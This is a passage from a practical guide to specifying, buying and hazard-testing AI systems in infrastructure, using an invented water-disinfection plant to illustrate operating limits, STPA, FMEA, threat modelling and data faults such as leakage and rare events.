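The tables also show that the invented design is flawed because its model doesn't take pH as an input. At a pH of 8, the same 1.0 mg/L needs 162 minutes, which is 45% longer, so two batches of water could give the model identical inputs and need quite different treatment. A plant that filters gets part of its protection from the filters, but the gap remains. The owner can add a pH sensor or make a range of pH one of the operating limits, the written conditions within which the model may work.

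Adding extra disinfectant to be safe can produce more disinfection byproducts, some of which increase the risk of cancer. EPA also limits these byproducts, but the invented model has no measurements of them. The owner could set a target range well below 4.0 mg/L and test for byproducts separately.

The draft below fits on a page. The ranges for flow, turbidity, temperature and pH would have to come from the plant's own records, but this plant is invented and has none.

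| Item | Draft requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit | The residual spends fewer hours outside the operators' target range than under the present controller, with no larger errors | Run each method in alternate weeks under supervision, after the other tests |
| Authority | The model sets the dose within limits that only an operator can change | Try to change a limit from the model's account |
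| Operating limits | Flow, turbidity, temperature and pH are within the listed ranges, and every sensor is working | Feed in values just outside each range, then blank and frozen readings |
| Unacceptable outcomes | Water leaves the plant with a residual below 0.2 or above 4.0 mg/L | Simulate extreme doses in both directions |
| Maximum dose | Blank until the hazard analysis | None yet |
| Timing | The model uses no reading more than five minutes old, and the fallback starts after ten minutes without a valid dose | Delay the data, then unplug the model's server |
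| Fallback | The old controller can dose by flow alone for five working days | Disconnect the residual sensor and run the plant |
| Changes | No new version runs until the owner accepts it | Try to install an unapproved version |

Filling in the blank row with 4.0 mg/L would confuse the dose with the residual. Dirty water uses up more chlorine, so a dose of 4.0 mg/L might leave too little after a storm and plenty on a clear day. The maximum dose has to come from a hazard analysis, which identifies what could go wrong.

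The system named in the fallback row may depend on the same sensor as the model, which is easy to miss. The invented plant's old controller adds chlorine in proportion to flow and then corrects the dose using the residual sensor. The model uses that sensor too, so one broken sensor would disable the model and make the old controller's corrections unreliable. If the continuous monitor fails, eCFR allows manual samples every four hours for up to five working days. The old controller therefore needs to work on flow alone for that long, while staff take the samples.

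Shutting off the water is not always a safe fallback. Federal rules let unfiltered water systems stop delivery automatically when the disinfectant residual drops below 0.2 mg/L, instead of installing backup equipment. But according to the eCFR, a utility can't use this option if the state decides that a shutoff would endanger health or interfere with firefighting. A specification that ends with "the system shuts down safely" may therefore omit the hardest part, which is what to do when a shutdown isn't safe.

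### Buying, building or customising

CISA and its partners list three ways an owner can get an AI system: buy a finished product, build one in house, or pay a supplier to adapt an existing one.

Buying a product is usually the quickest option, and if it has many customers, they may already have found its worst faults. But the buyer has the least say over the design and shares any remaining flaw with every other customer. CISA also advises making sure that the company supplying the plant's OT agrees to the product. Otherwise, the two suppliers could easily blame each other when something breaks.

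An owner that builds its own model has complete control over the design and can choose a simple one, but must also test and repair the model for as long as it runs. A utility with one keen data scientist can build a dosing model, but will have trouble maintaining it once that person leaves.

Customising a standard product can combine the drawbacks of standard and purpose-built ones. Suppose the supplier of the invented plant's model retrains its standard product on the plant's data. The result is a new model that no other customer has used, so the standard product's test results don't fully apply to it. The next standard update may also undo the changes. The owner should ask who will retest the adapted version each time it changes, and get the answer in writing.

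For the invented plant, the best option is probably to buy a product that runs on the plant's own computers, provided that the owner's engineers build and control the output limiter. Whichever option an owner chooses, the contract should assign responsibility for every line of the specification. Otherwise, if a consultant connects one company's model to another's controller, the consultant and both companies can each reasonably assume that someone else has set the maximum dose.

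### What to get from the supplier

A buyer should first find out what is in the product. A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the components of a piece of software. CISA wrote in 2023 that these lists should also cover AI models and their data, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). The current general standard, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), calls for a new list with every version. Whoever writes the list should mark missing information as either unknown or withheld, which shows the buyer what to ask about first.

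The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has published a voluntary list of what to add for AI. For someone looking for design flaws, the most useful entries are the model's known limitations, the older models it came from and the origin of its training data. The entry on older models can reveal that two suppliers that seem independent have built on the same model. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance*, a notice for water utilities, points out that such a list can also show which outside services a system depends on.

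Another entry is a hash, a short code computed from the model's file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code, so an owner can check that the model in the plant is the one that passed the tests.

A component list would not show that the invented plant has no maximum dose. The G7 group considered including a system's level of autonomy in these lists but decided against it, partly because jurisdictions may handle it differently, so the owner will have to specify the level of autonomy.

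The supplier should report test results separately for each condition. An average accuracy of 99% means little to the invented plant if the supplier never tested the system on cold, muddy water. CISA suggests finding out whether the supplier's tests included the same operating system versions and communication protocols that the plant uses. The owner also needs a contractual right to test the system or hire someone to test it, since a software licence may otherwise restrict this.

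Suppliers commonly report security vulnerabilities to customers. CISA and its partners want them to also disclose any indication that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. This could be one of the most valuable terms in the contract. If a dosing model malfunctions in one town, the supplier should tell every other town using it the same day. The guidance sets no deadline, so the owner will have to negotiate one.

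The contract should also let the operator switch off the AI features without the supplier's help. This is only useful if the device can still control its equipment, such as a pump, with the AI off. Some OT devices with built-in AI need an internet connection to work, so the owner should ask whether the product can run without the supplier's cloud, and then test it with the cloud disconnected.

Suppliers can also go out of business. Lee expects a correction in the AI market at some point and advises asking for warranties and commitments to continue the service. These are worth having, but a bankrupt company can't be relied on to honor them. Lee also suggests keeping the ability to run without AI, which is the better protection.

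### Hosted models that change

The list of supplier terms from CISA and its partners doesn't include control over updates, which is a serious gap if the model runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can replace a hosted model at any time, perhaps with one that is better on average. The owner's tests would then apply to a model no longer in use. If the invented plant's supplier changed the model at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the new version would set 744 doses before staff arrived at 8 a.m. on Monday.

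Component lists are little help here. CISA acknowledges that hosted software changes so often that a new list for every change could overwhelm both supplier and customer. Under the G7 guidance, people compiling a list should enter the hash as unknown if they don't have the model's file.

The best contract term requires the supplier to keep the same version in place until the owner accepts a new one, and to give the owner enough notice to test it. But a plant that refuses all updates also keeps old vulnerabilities, so the supplier should deliver urgent security fixes separately from changes to the model wherever it can. It should also say how long it will support each version, since few suppliers will run an old one forever.

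Owners can do some checking themselves. The hypothetical plant could save 200 sets of past readings and send them to the model every night through a test connection that doesn't reach the pump. If the model always gives the same dose for the same readings, any difference means that something has changed. A difference is less conclusive with a language model, because developers usually build in some randomness. The test would also miss a change that affects only conditions outside the 200 sets, so the owner should include readings from some storms and sensor failures.

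### Owners with little bargaining power

A town of 3,000 people can't dictate terms to a large technology company, but it can ask for documents that the company already has to produce for someone else. For example, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of digital products to include a software bill of materials (SBOM) in their technical documentation, so a supplier that sells in Europe will have trouble arguing that it can't produce one. Neighbouring utilities can also buy together, or at least send suppliers the same list of questions.

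Standard wording for requirements would help. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, April 2026) announced that NIST would develop guidance to help infrastructure operators explain their requirements to developers and suppliers. The paper is only a concept note and has no contract terms to copy, but small owners probably have the most to gain from the finished guidance.

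Some of the strongest protections don't need the supplier's agreement. The town can limit the model to giving advice, put its own limiter between the model and the pump, and practise running the plant without AI. It can choose a less accurate product that runs on site over a more accurate one that changes without warning. If the supplier won't explain how the product fails or let anyone turn it off, the town can keep its current controller.

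## Finding hazards before testing starts

Engineers write tests for conditions they have thought of, so a system can pass every test and still fail in a condition nobody considered. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that needed to shut off its engines at touchdown. Sensors on its legs were meant to detect the landing, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected this, but nobody had put it in the software requirements. The software treated a false signal as a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Tests based on the written requirements would not have caught the error.

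Running more tests doesn't help if they all vary the same things. The invented dosing model has four inputs, and ten values of each make 10,000 combinations. A simulator could run them all, but none would reveal that the model should also account for pH. To find that gap, someone has to think about the water instead of the model. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that the most serious AI vulnerabilities in infrastructure come less from outright malfunction than from designs that don't allow for surprises. They don't measure this, but Waymo's backlog in the San Francisco power cut fits the description.

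A hazard analysis is an organised search for such gaps, and it can begin before anyone builds or buys the system. Two methods complement each other well, one working back from the harm to its causes and the other working forward from the parts to their effects.

### From losses to scenarios

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a four-step method that starts from the harm to be prevented. It treats safety as a control problem, so it can find accidents in which every part works but something gives a wrong command.

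The analysts first list the losses that the people affected would find unacceptable. At the invented plant, these are illness or injury from the water and a town without water. The analysts then name the hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss in the worst conditions. Three are enough for this example: water leaves the plant with too little chlorine, it leaves with too much, or it stops flowing.

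A broken sensor is a cause of a hazard, so it doesn't belong on this list. Leveson and Thomas warn that naming parts this early makes it easy to overlook other causes. They also advise listing only things that designers can control. Engineers at a nuclear plant can't control the wind, for example, but they can control whether the plant releases radioactive material.

Second, the analysts draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down the page and feedback running up. The invented plant's operator is at the top, followed by the model, the pump's controller, and the pump. The supplier belongs on the diagram too if it can change the model. The diagram shows that the operator and the model rely on the same chlorine sensor, so neither can catch the sensor's errors. It also shows that the model gets no confirmation that the pump delivered the last dose.

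Third, the analysts take each command and look for conditions in which it would be unsafe. There are four forms to check.

| Form | Unsafe action at the invented plant | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| No dose | The model sends no dose while water is flowing | Too little chlorine |
| Wrong dose | The model sends a clear-weather dose during a storm | Too little chlorine |
| Wrong dose | The model sends a storm dose when the water is clear | Too much chlorine |
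| Wrong time | The model raises the dose only after muddy water has passed the pump | Too little chlorine |
| Wrong duration | The model keeps up a storm dose after the water clears | Too much chlorine |
| Wrong duration | The model ends a storm dose while the water is still muddy | Too little chlorine |

Every entry needs to state the conditions it applies to, because a high dose is dangerous in clear water but necessary after a storm. Leveson and Thomas call the four forms "provably complete", but the analysis can still be incomplete, because an analyst can work through all four without thinking of pH.

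The first row shows a gap in the plant's draft specification. The fallback starts after ten minutes without a valid dose, but nobody has decided what the pump does in the meantime. If it stops, ten minutes' worth of water gets no chlorine, and if it repeats the last dose, that dose may no longer be right.

The rows on wrong doses show why the maximum dose, still blank in the specification, is hard to set. If clear water uses up 1 mg/L of chlorine and storm water uses up 5 mg/L, the maximum dose can't exceed 5 mg/L without pushing the residual in clear water above 4.0 mg/L. But that dose would leave no chlorine in storm water. The plant therefore needs either a limit that changes with the water or a low one that the operator can raise.

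Fourth, the analysts write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could happen and how a correct command could fail to work, for instance because the chlorine tank is empty. In one scenario for the invented plant, a storm muddies the river, and dirt coats the chlorine sensor so that it reads high. The model then lowers the dose just when the water needs more, while the operator's screen shows a normal residual.

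The handbook calls for scenarios because a list with "storm" on one line and "sensor fault" on another would miss how the two combine. Scenarios are also the hardest part to write. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) later proposed a more formal structure for them, partly because new analysts can get stuck and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps.

The scenarios are most useful when they lead to testable requirements. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) applies STPA to a robot that assists with breast imaging and describes turning the findings into measures such as time limits and confirmation steps. For the scenario above, the requirement might be that an alarm sounds when the chlorine reading rises while the water gets muddier.

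### Starting from the parts

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the equipment part by part and write down how each part could fail, what would happen next and how anyone would notice.

One row for the invented plant covers a chlorine sensor that reads high. If the model targets a residual of 1.0 mg/L and the sensor reads 0.9 mg/L too high, the true residual will be 0.1 mg/L, half the legal minimum for water entering the pipes. No alarm sounds, because the sensor reading matches the target. The old controller would make the same mistake unless it dosed by flow alone. Staff could catch the fault by testing a sample by hand, but if they do that once a day, the model could set 288 doses before the next test.

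FMEA is good at finding ordinary wear and breakage, especially when the owner has kept records. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) describes a software search of 1,312 maintenance records for blowout preventers, the large valves that seal oil wells. The search found recurring problems such as damaged seals, though experts still had to resolve ambiguous entries.

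But FMEA is poor at finding flaws that involve no failure. The missing pH input would not get a row, because no part is broken. Nor would the storm scenario, since FMEA usually considers one failure at a time. Analysts also spend effort on failures that matter little for safety, such as a burnt-out lamp on a spare panel. Slides published by INCOSE, the international council of systems engineers, show two overlapping circles, one for scenarios with failures, which FMEA covers, and one for unsafe scenarios, which STPA aims to cover.

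Leveson and Thomas go further, writing that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, plus many more, in much less time. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA, so independent evidence is more convincing. In *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016), 21 students in Stuttgart tried STPA, FMEA and fault trees, which trace an accident back through combinations of failures. STPA was the most effective at finding software safety requirements, but it took the longest. Experienced engineers might be faster, but an owner should not expect STPA to save time. For a plant with both old pumps and a new model, it makes sense to use STPA for the whole system and FMEA for the equipment whose failure could cause one of the hazards.

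### The trouble with multiplied scores

Many teams finish an FMEA by scoring each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. They multiply the scores and deal with the highest results first. The resulting ranking is much less reliable than it looks, but the method is popular because it turns a long worksheet into a list of priorities.

An analyst might give the faulty chlorine sensor 9 for severity, 3 for likelihood and 8 for difficulty of detection, which multiply to 216. A colleague who scored each item one point lower would get 112, and one who scored each a point higher would get 360. The highest result is more than three times the lowest, even though the analysts' scores differ by at most two points on each item.

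Multiplying the ranks can also put failures in the wrong order. A failure that could kill people but is rare and fairly easy to detect might score 10 × 2 × 2 = 40. A nuisance that is more common and harder to detect might score 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 and get attention first. The mistake is treating ranks as quantities. A severity of 8 is worse than a severity of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad.

Likelihood is usually the least reliable of the three scores. The handbook describes aircraft batteries whose maker had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. Likelihood is even harder to score for software because software doesn't wear out at random. If the invented plant's controller has no maximum dose, it will pass on an excessive dose every time it receives one.

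Risk scores also vary among experts, and between experts and AI models. *Evaluating the Reliability of Multiple Large Language Models in Risk Assessment* (2026) compared five models with senior security professionals on 18 questions about cybersecurity scenarios. The models consistently gave lower ratings. The study concludes that they underestimate risk, but the questions have no known correct answers, so the professionals may have been too cautious. Either way, a team that switched from experts to a model would get lower risk scores even if its system had not changed.

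A better approach is to sort failures by the worst loss they could cause. At the invented plant, the team tests for any failure that could make people ill, however unlikely it seems. The team can use likelihood to decide the order of the work, but not to remove a failure from the list.

### Asking what an attacker could do

Threat modelling means looking for ways someone could cause harm on purpose. Analysts ask who might want to, what they could reach and what they could do from there. A team that has used STPA has already done much of this work, because the handbook adds only the question of whether an adversary could cause each scenario. An attacker might fake, block or delay a reading or a command.

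The chlorine sensor in the earlier example can read high because of dirt or because an intruder adds 0.9 mg/L to every reading. The effect on the water is the same, but the intruder can also wait for a storm and silence the alarm. This makes the daily hand sample more valuable than it first appears, since nobody can alter a handheld test kit through the plant's network.

Sharma and Pursiainen call a vulnerability "mixed" when an outside pressure exploits a weakness inside the system. The missing maximum dose becomes a mixed vulnerability as soon as an intruder can send the controller a number, so the safety and security teams have little reason to analyse it separately.

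The analysts then list everyone and everything that can change a reading, a command or the model itself. For the invented plant, the list might include an engineer's laptop and the supplier's remote link. If the plant used a language model, an attacker could also manipulate it through the text it reads. CISA also warns that gathering a plant's operating data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage. Someone who stole the dosing model's records could work out which false readings produce the lowest dose, so the stored data need protection even though they don't control anything.

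### Putting everything on one list

Three analyses of the same plant will produce many overlapping entries. The dirty sensor may appear in all of them under different names, and if each team keeps its own list, each may assume that another is handling it. The owner should merge entries when one repair would fix both, and keep every cause in the merged entry so that the test covers them all.

Each entry also needs one named person responsible for it, not just a department. The list below uses job titles because the plant is invented.

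| Hazard | Scenario | Found by | Owner | Planned test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little chlorine | The sensor reads high because of dirt or tampering | All three | Instrument technician | Add 0.9 mg/L to the reading and see whether anything raises an alarm |
| Too little chlorine | The pH rises and the model doesn't respond | STPA | Process engineer | Simulate a rise from pH 7 to 8 with all other readings unchanged |
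| Too little chlorine | The pump has no instructions until the fallback starts | STPA | Control engineer | Disconnect the model and record what the pump does for ten minutes |
| Too little chlorine | The tank is empty or the pump is blocked | STPA and FMEA | Maintenance supervisor | Close the chlorine line during a shutdown and time the alarm |
| Too much chlorine | A storm dose continues after the water clears | STPA | Process engineer | Replay the last hours of several past storms |
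| Too much chlorine | The controller accepts an extreme dose from the model or an intruder | STPA and threat modelling | Control engineer | Send extreme doses with the pump disconnected |
| No water | An automatic shutdown cuts off supply during a fire | STPA | Operations manager | Rehearse the decision with the fire service |

Several of these tests will fail at first. The pH test is certain to fail because the model has no pH input. Planning the tests now lets the owner demand a repair before paying for the system. An entry should stay open until its test passes or an authorized manager accepts the remaining risk in writing.

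### Letting AI draft the analysis

Because a thorough hazard analysis takes skilled people a lot of time, much recent research uses language models for part of the work. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help apply STPA to an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 kinds of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Going through all the losses with the model took a few minutes and cost less than $2.

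With people supervising, the model then merged the 1,159 hazards, most of which were repeats, into 50. Some were useful. For example, the researchers had not expected to find that the app might recommend trails in hazardous conditions. The list also included the lack of a central dashboard, which is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard. The handbook recommends grouping hazards once there are more than about seven to ten, so even 50 is a lot.

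Counts of unsafe actions also depend on how finely an analyst divides the commands. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool that creates a slot for each of the four unsafe forms of every command. With models from five vendors, it listed between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system. If an analyst at the invented plant split "set the dose" into "raise the dose" and "lower the dose", the tool would create eight slots instead of four, though the plant would be no more dangerous.

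Comparing two lists is also difficult because they may use different names for the same thing. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between models that had only named the same controllers differently. When Tetteh and colleagues matched entries by meaning instead of shared words, measured agreement rose by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry.

An AI-drafted hazard study can resemble an expert's and still be mostly wrong. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, had four models draft a hazard and operability (HAZOP) study, which asks what would happen if flow, pressure or another condition departed from its intended value. Every draft scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid. The most prolific model wrote about 34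 scenarios per worksheet, so even at the 37% rate fewer than 13 would have been valid. The models included GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best, and newer models would probably do better. Even so, the result is a good reason to distrust any study that reports only similarity to expert work.

Other drafts are accurate but incomplete. In *From Documents to Database* (2025), a model used reference documents to list the places where 12 types of equipment could fail. With the whole document available, 99% of its entries were correct, but it found only 84% of the places in the experts' lists. An FMEA built on that draft would omit the rest. Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, reports that in a small manufacturing case, its structured AI workflow took less expert effort than a traditional workshop but produced less complete results than experts working alone.

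How engineers use an AI draft may matter as much as its quality. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) argues that engineers who read the draft first will spend most of their time checking it and look less for what it missed. Siddique's estimate that checking takes 60% to 70% of their effort is a guess, not a measurement. Siddique proposes that engineers do their own analysis first and then ask the AI to find gaps, which seems sensible and easy to try.

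In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) asked 11 teams of young chatbot users to think of risks from a companion chatbot. Teams that started from an AI-generated list came up with more risks than teams that started from a list by AI practitioners. But every team started from a list, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have done without one.

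None of these counts shows how many hazards everyone missed. Ecologists estimate fish populations from the overlap between two catches, and the same method can be used for hazards. If one analyst at the invented plant finds 20 scenarios, another finds 15, and 10 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are probably still missing. This works only if the analysts search independently. If both read the same AI draft first, they might have 14 scenarios in common instead of 10. The estimate would then drop to about 21, the number they had already found, and the list would look complete because they had both searched in the same places.

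## Faults in training data and learned behaviour

Machine-learning models learn their behaviour from training data, so they can be unreliable in conditions the data doesn't cover. A hazard analysis can list floods, for example, without anyone checking whether the training data includes one. The usual accuracy test often misses such gaps because the test cases come from the same records. A model can score well even if its target was badly chosen, it uses inputs that won't be available in use, its data contains too few rare events, or it relies on misleading correlations in the records. Even a sound model can lose accuracy when conditions change after training.

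### Training for the wrong target

Developers train a model to match a number in the records, called the target. If the target is only a proxy for what the owner wants, the model can get better at matching it without getting better at the job.

At the invented dosing plant, the easiest training target is the dose that past operators chose, since the plant has a record of it for every five minutes. A model trained on those doses learns to copy the operators. If the night shift habitually added extra chlorine to be safe, the model will too, and the accuracy test will count the extra as correct. A better target is the dose that would have left the right residual, which engineers can estimate from how much chlorine the water used up.

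Electricity records can understate demand during power cuts. When the Texas grid ran short of power during Winter Storm Uri in February 2021, it cut customers off, so the recorded load for those hours was lower than the demand. *Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (Abubakkar, Debnath and Mia, 2026) presents a Texas demand model whose training years include February 2021. Unless someone corrects the data for those hours, a model could learn from it that demand drops in the worst cold.

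The usual sign of a bad proxy is that the model scores well but the service doesn't improve. Staff can check for this by measuring the real aim independently in a sample of cases and scoring the model against the results. At the invented plant, they could use a few hundred hand-tested water samples to work out what residual the model's doses would have left. If some of the doses scored as its largest errors would have produced better water, the target is wrong.

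### Information the model won't have in use

Data leakage occurs when training data contain clues to the answer that will be missing or arrive too late when the model is used. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on ink marks doctors had drawn around lesions they already thought were cancerous. Those marks may be missing when the model is used to help make the diagnosis, because a doctor may not yet have assessed the lesion.

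Readings from the invented plant's chlorine sensor could cause data leakage. Suppose each row of the training table pairs a dose with the residual recorded in the same five minutes, after the chlorine went in. The model can then predict the dose from its effect. It will score very well in tests but much worse at the plant, where the dose has to be set before that residual exists.

In demand forecasting, the information missing in service is often the actual weather. *Physics-Informed Fractional Load Forecasting With Memory-Aware Break Detection for Reserve Scheduling* (Nikseresht, 2026) reports an average error of 1.56% for day-ahead forecasts in New England, but every model in the comparison received the temperatures that actually occurred. This is a fair way to compare models, and Nikseresht states it openly. However, a utility has to use a weather forecast, so its error will be higher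 than 1.56%.

Errors in weather forecasts can cause large errors in load forecasts. On 22 January, PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 US states, forecast a peak of 147 gigawatts (GW) for the morning of 27 January (*January Cold Weather Operations*, 2026). Monitoring Analytics (2026), which monitors PJM's markets, reports that load stayed under 140 GW throughout the storm, so the forecast was at least 5% too high. Temperatures on the 27th were 6°F warmer than predicted. PJM doesn't say whether its load model uses AI, but any model given the same weather forecast would have had the same trouble.

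School closures also reduced demand, but schools announce them between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m., after PJM's 1 p.m. deadline for publishing its day-ahead forecast. A model trained on past data with a column for closures would therefore perform better in tests than in service.

Leakage tends to show up as an implausibly high score, or one that drops sharply when a single input is removed. Engineers can check for it reliably by recording when each input becomes available, then rebuilding every test case using only the inputs available at the time of the decision. At the invented plant, they would use the residual from five minutes earlier.

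### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems' sepsis model seems to have had both faults. Epic, which makes hospital record software, released the model in 2018 to score patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Several outside studies later found that it performed poorly, including one at the University of Michigan in 2021.

Researchers commonly grade sepsis prediction models by the chance that a random patient with sepsis scores higher than a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1. In outside tests, Epic's first sepsis model ranged from 0.47, no better than guessing, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

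Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest two reasons why a sepsis prediction model may have performed poorly. The model used antibiotic orders as an input, but a doctor who orders antibiotics probably already suspects an infection, so the warning may come too late to help. The developers had also compared the model's predictions with non-clinical labels, which are a proxy for sepsis.

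Epic released a second version in 2022 that addressed these problems and let each hospital tune the model to its own patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, while the old version ran silently on the same patients. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and the old one between 0.65 and 0.84. This time the independent results were consistent with Epic's own tests, which had given the new version 0.83 to 0.86.

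The new model still raises many false alarms. When the researchers set it to catch 60% of sepsis cases, between 74% and 87% of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis. The cut-off score needed to catch 60% was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, although both had bought the same product. If Michigan had copied Emory's setting, it would have missed many more patients. Infrastructure owners are likely to have similar problems when they reuse another plant's alarm settings. Replacing a weak model can also take years. In August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using Epic's first version.

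### Too few rare events

Models are usually trained to reduce their average error, which rare events hardly affect. A model can therefore do very well overall and badly in the few hours that matter most. The best evidence of this comes from weather forecasting, which matters directly to grids because their operators plan around forecasts of heat, cold and wind.

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), first released in August 2025, compared leading AI models with HRES, a physics-based model run by the European weather centre ECMWF. The comparison used every case in 2020 in which the weather broke the local record for that month set between 1979 and 2017, the years that most of the AI models had trained on. There were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records.

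Most of the AI models beat HRES across all weather, but HRES beat all of them on record-breaking events at almost every forecast length. The AI models forecast heat records too cool and cold records too warm. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if each model had a soft cap near the most extreme value in its training data. The models also tended to miss the same events, so an owner who bought two of them for safety would have gained less protection than expected.

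*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, October 2026) argues that the earlier comparison was unfair because its AI models were trained to give a single forecast, the average of the possible outcomes. If tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or a record 40°C, such a model will forecast 35°C and never predict the record. HRES simulates one possible course of the weather, so it can predict 40°C.

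Wessel and colleagues compared ensemble forecasts of heat over land in 2022. Each ensemble was a set of 50 or more forecasts showing a range of outcomes. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in ECMWF's ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for the AI model WeatherNext2. The AI ensembles also gave better probabilities for records in every region.

This is strong evidence that AI models can forecast record heat, but it has limits that matter to a grid company. The figures above compare the forecasts with ECMWF's own estimate of the weather. Against readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI ensembles missed 50% to 52% of records, meaning that the temperature was higher than anything they had forecast. ECMWF's physics-based ensemble missed 62% to 63%. A standard statistical correction also cut the physics-based ensemble's misses to 9% to 16% when measured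 against ECMWF's estimate, although it then predicted records too often.

The reply did not test cold or wind either, although the earlier study had found the same weakness there and these conditions are the greatest threat to a grid in winter. Zhang's team is now also testing AI ensembles, according to Physics World. Until there are results, an owner should ask a forecast supplier for the full range of outcomes and for its record on local extremes, measured at local stations.

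### A flood at the invented dosing plant

Suppose the dosing model trained on 315,360 readings from three dry years, in which turbidity never rose above 18 NTU. Suppose also that the right dose in mg/L is 1.8 plus a tenth of the turbidity in NTU. Clear water at 2 NTU then needs 2.0 mg/L, and the muddiest water in the training data needs 3.6 mg/L.

The developers set aside a random 10% of the readings for testing and find an average error of only 0.04 mg/L. The test is far too easy, because the model can score well by memorising nearly identical readings. Water changes little in five minutes, and with a random split, 99% of the test readings have at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. (Both neighbours land in the test set only 10% × 10% = 1% of the time.)

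A better test is to train the model on the other three seasons and test it on the winters, when all the storms in the data occurred. A coverage table then shows how much evidence there is for each kind of water. The plant and the figures are invented.

| Turbidity (NTU) | Readings in three years | Separate storms | Error with a random split (mg/L) | Error with winters held out (mg/L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
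| Under 5 | 312,480 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5 to 10 | 2,592 | 9 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 10 to 20 | 288 | 1 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Over 20 | 0 | 0 | Untested | Untested |

With the winters held out, the training data contains no water above 5 NTU, and the model stops raising the dose at about 2.3 mg/L. Many tree-based models behave this way because they can't predict values beyond the range in their training data. The problem shows only in the separate rows. More than 96% of winter readings are of clear water, so the overall average error for the winters is about 0.06 mg/L, which would not raise much concern.

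The number of storms matters more than the number of readings. The 288 readings between 10 and 20 NTU all come from one day, so they provide less evidence than 288 independent readings would.

Then the river floods and turbidity reaches 42 NTU. The water needs 6.0 mg/L of chlorine, of which it will use up 5. The finished model, trained on all three years, gives no more than 3.6 mg/L, the highest dose in its training data. The water uses up all of that chlorine and leaves with none. No split of the old records could have tested this because they contain no flood, but the empty bottom row shows the gap before the model is turned on. The owner can make 20 NTU an operating limit, or 10 if one storm seems too little evidence, and must then make sure the fallback can handle a flood.

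Electricity researchers already split data by time. Abubakkar and colleagues trained a model on data from 2018 to 2022, tuned it on 2023, tested it on 2024 and 2025, and scored extreme hours separately. The average error was 1.18%. However, the model forecasts only the next hour, which is much easier than forecasting the next day and of little use to someone deciding which power stations to start tomorrow.

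Splitting results by month can be just as revealing. In *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026), the error of a leading group of models was about twice as high from December to March as in August. Cold days were harder to forecast because people in this hot city run their heaters irregularly. Testing only on summer heat, the obvious danger there, would have missed these larger errors.

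### Equal scores, different models

Two models can get the same test score and still have learned different things. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification, meaning that the data and the test do not determine which of many possible models the training will produce. The result may depend only on the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting point.

Suppose that, outside storms, water at the invented plant is cloudier in summer, and its turbidity in NTU is always a fifth of its temperature in °C. Water at 10°C is then at 2 NTU, and water at 20°C is at 4 NTU. One model learns that the dose in mg/L is 1.8 plus a tenth of the turbidity, and another learns that it is 1.8 plus a fiftieth of the temperature. Both give 2.0 mg/L at 10°C and 2.2 mg/L at 20°C, but the second model is wrong in storms. In a winter flood at 5°C and 42 NTU, it gives 1.9 mg/L, while the first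 model gives 6.0 mg/L. Storms are so rare that these mistakes add less than 0.01 mg/L to the second model's average error.

D'Amour and colleagues tested for this by retraining models with only arbitrary details changed, such as the random seed, and then giving them harder tests. They found it in every area they tried, from image recognition to predictions from medical records. When the problem is present, the retrained models score about the same on the ordinary test but differently on the harder ones. If they all fail in the same way, the cause is more likely a fault in the data.

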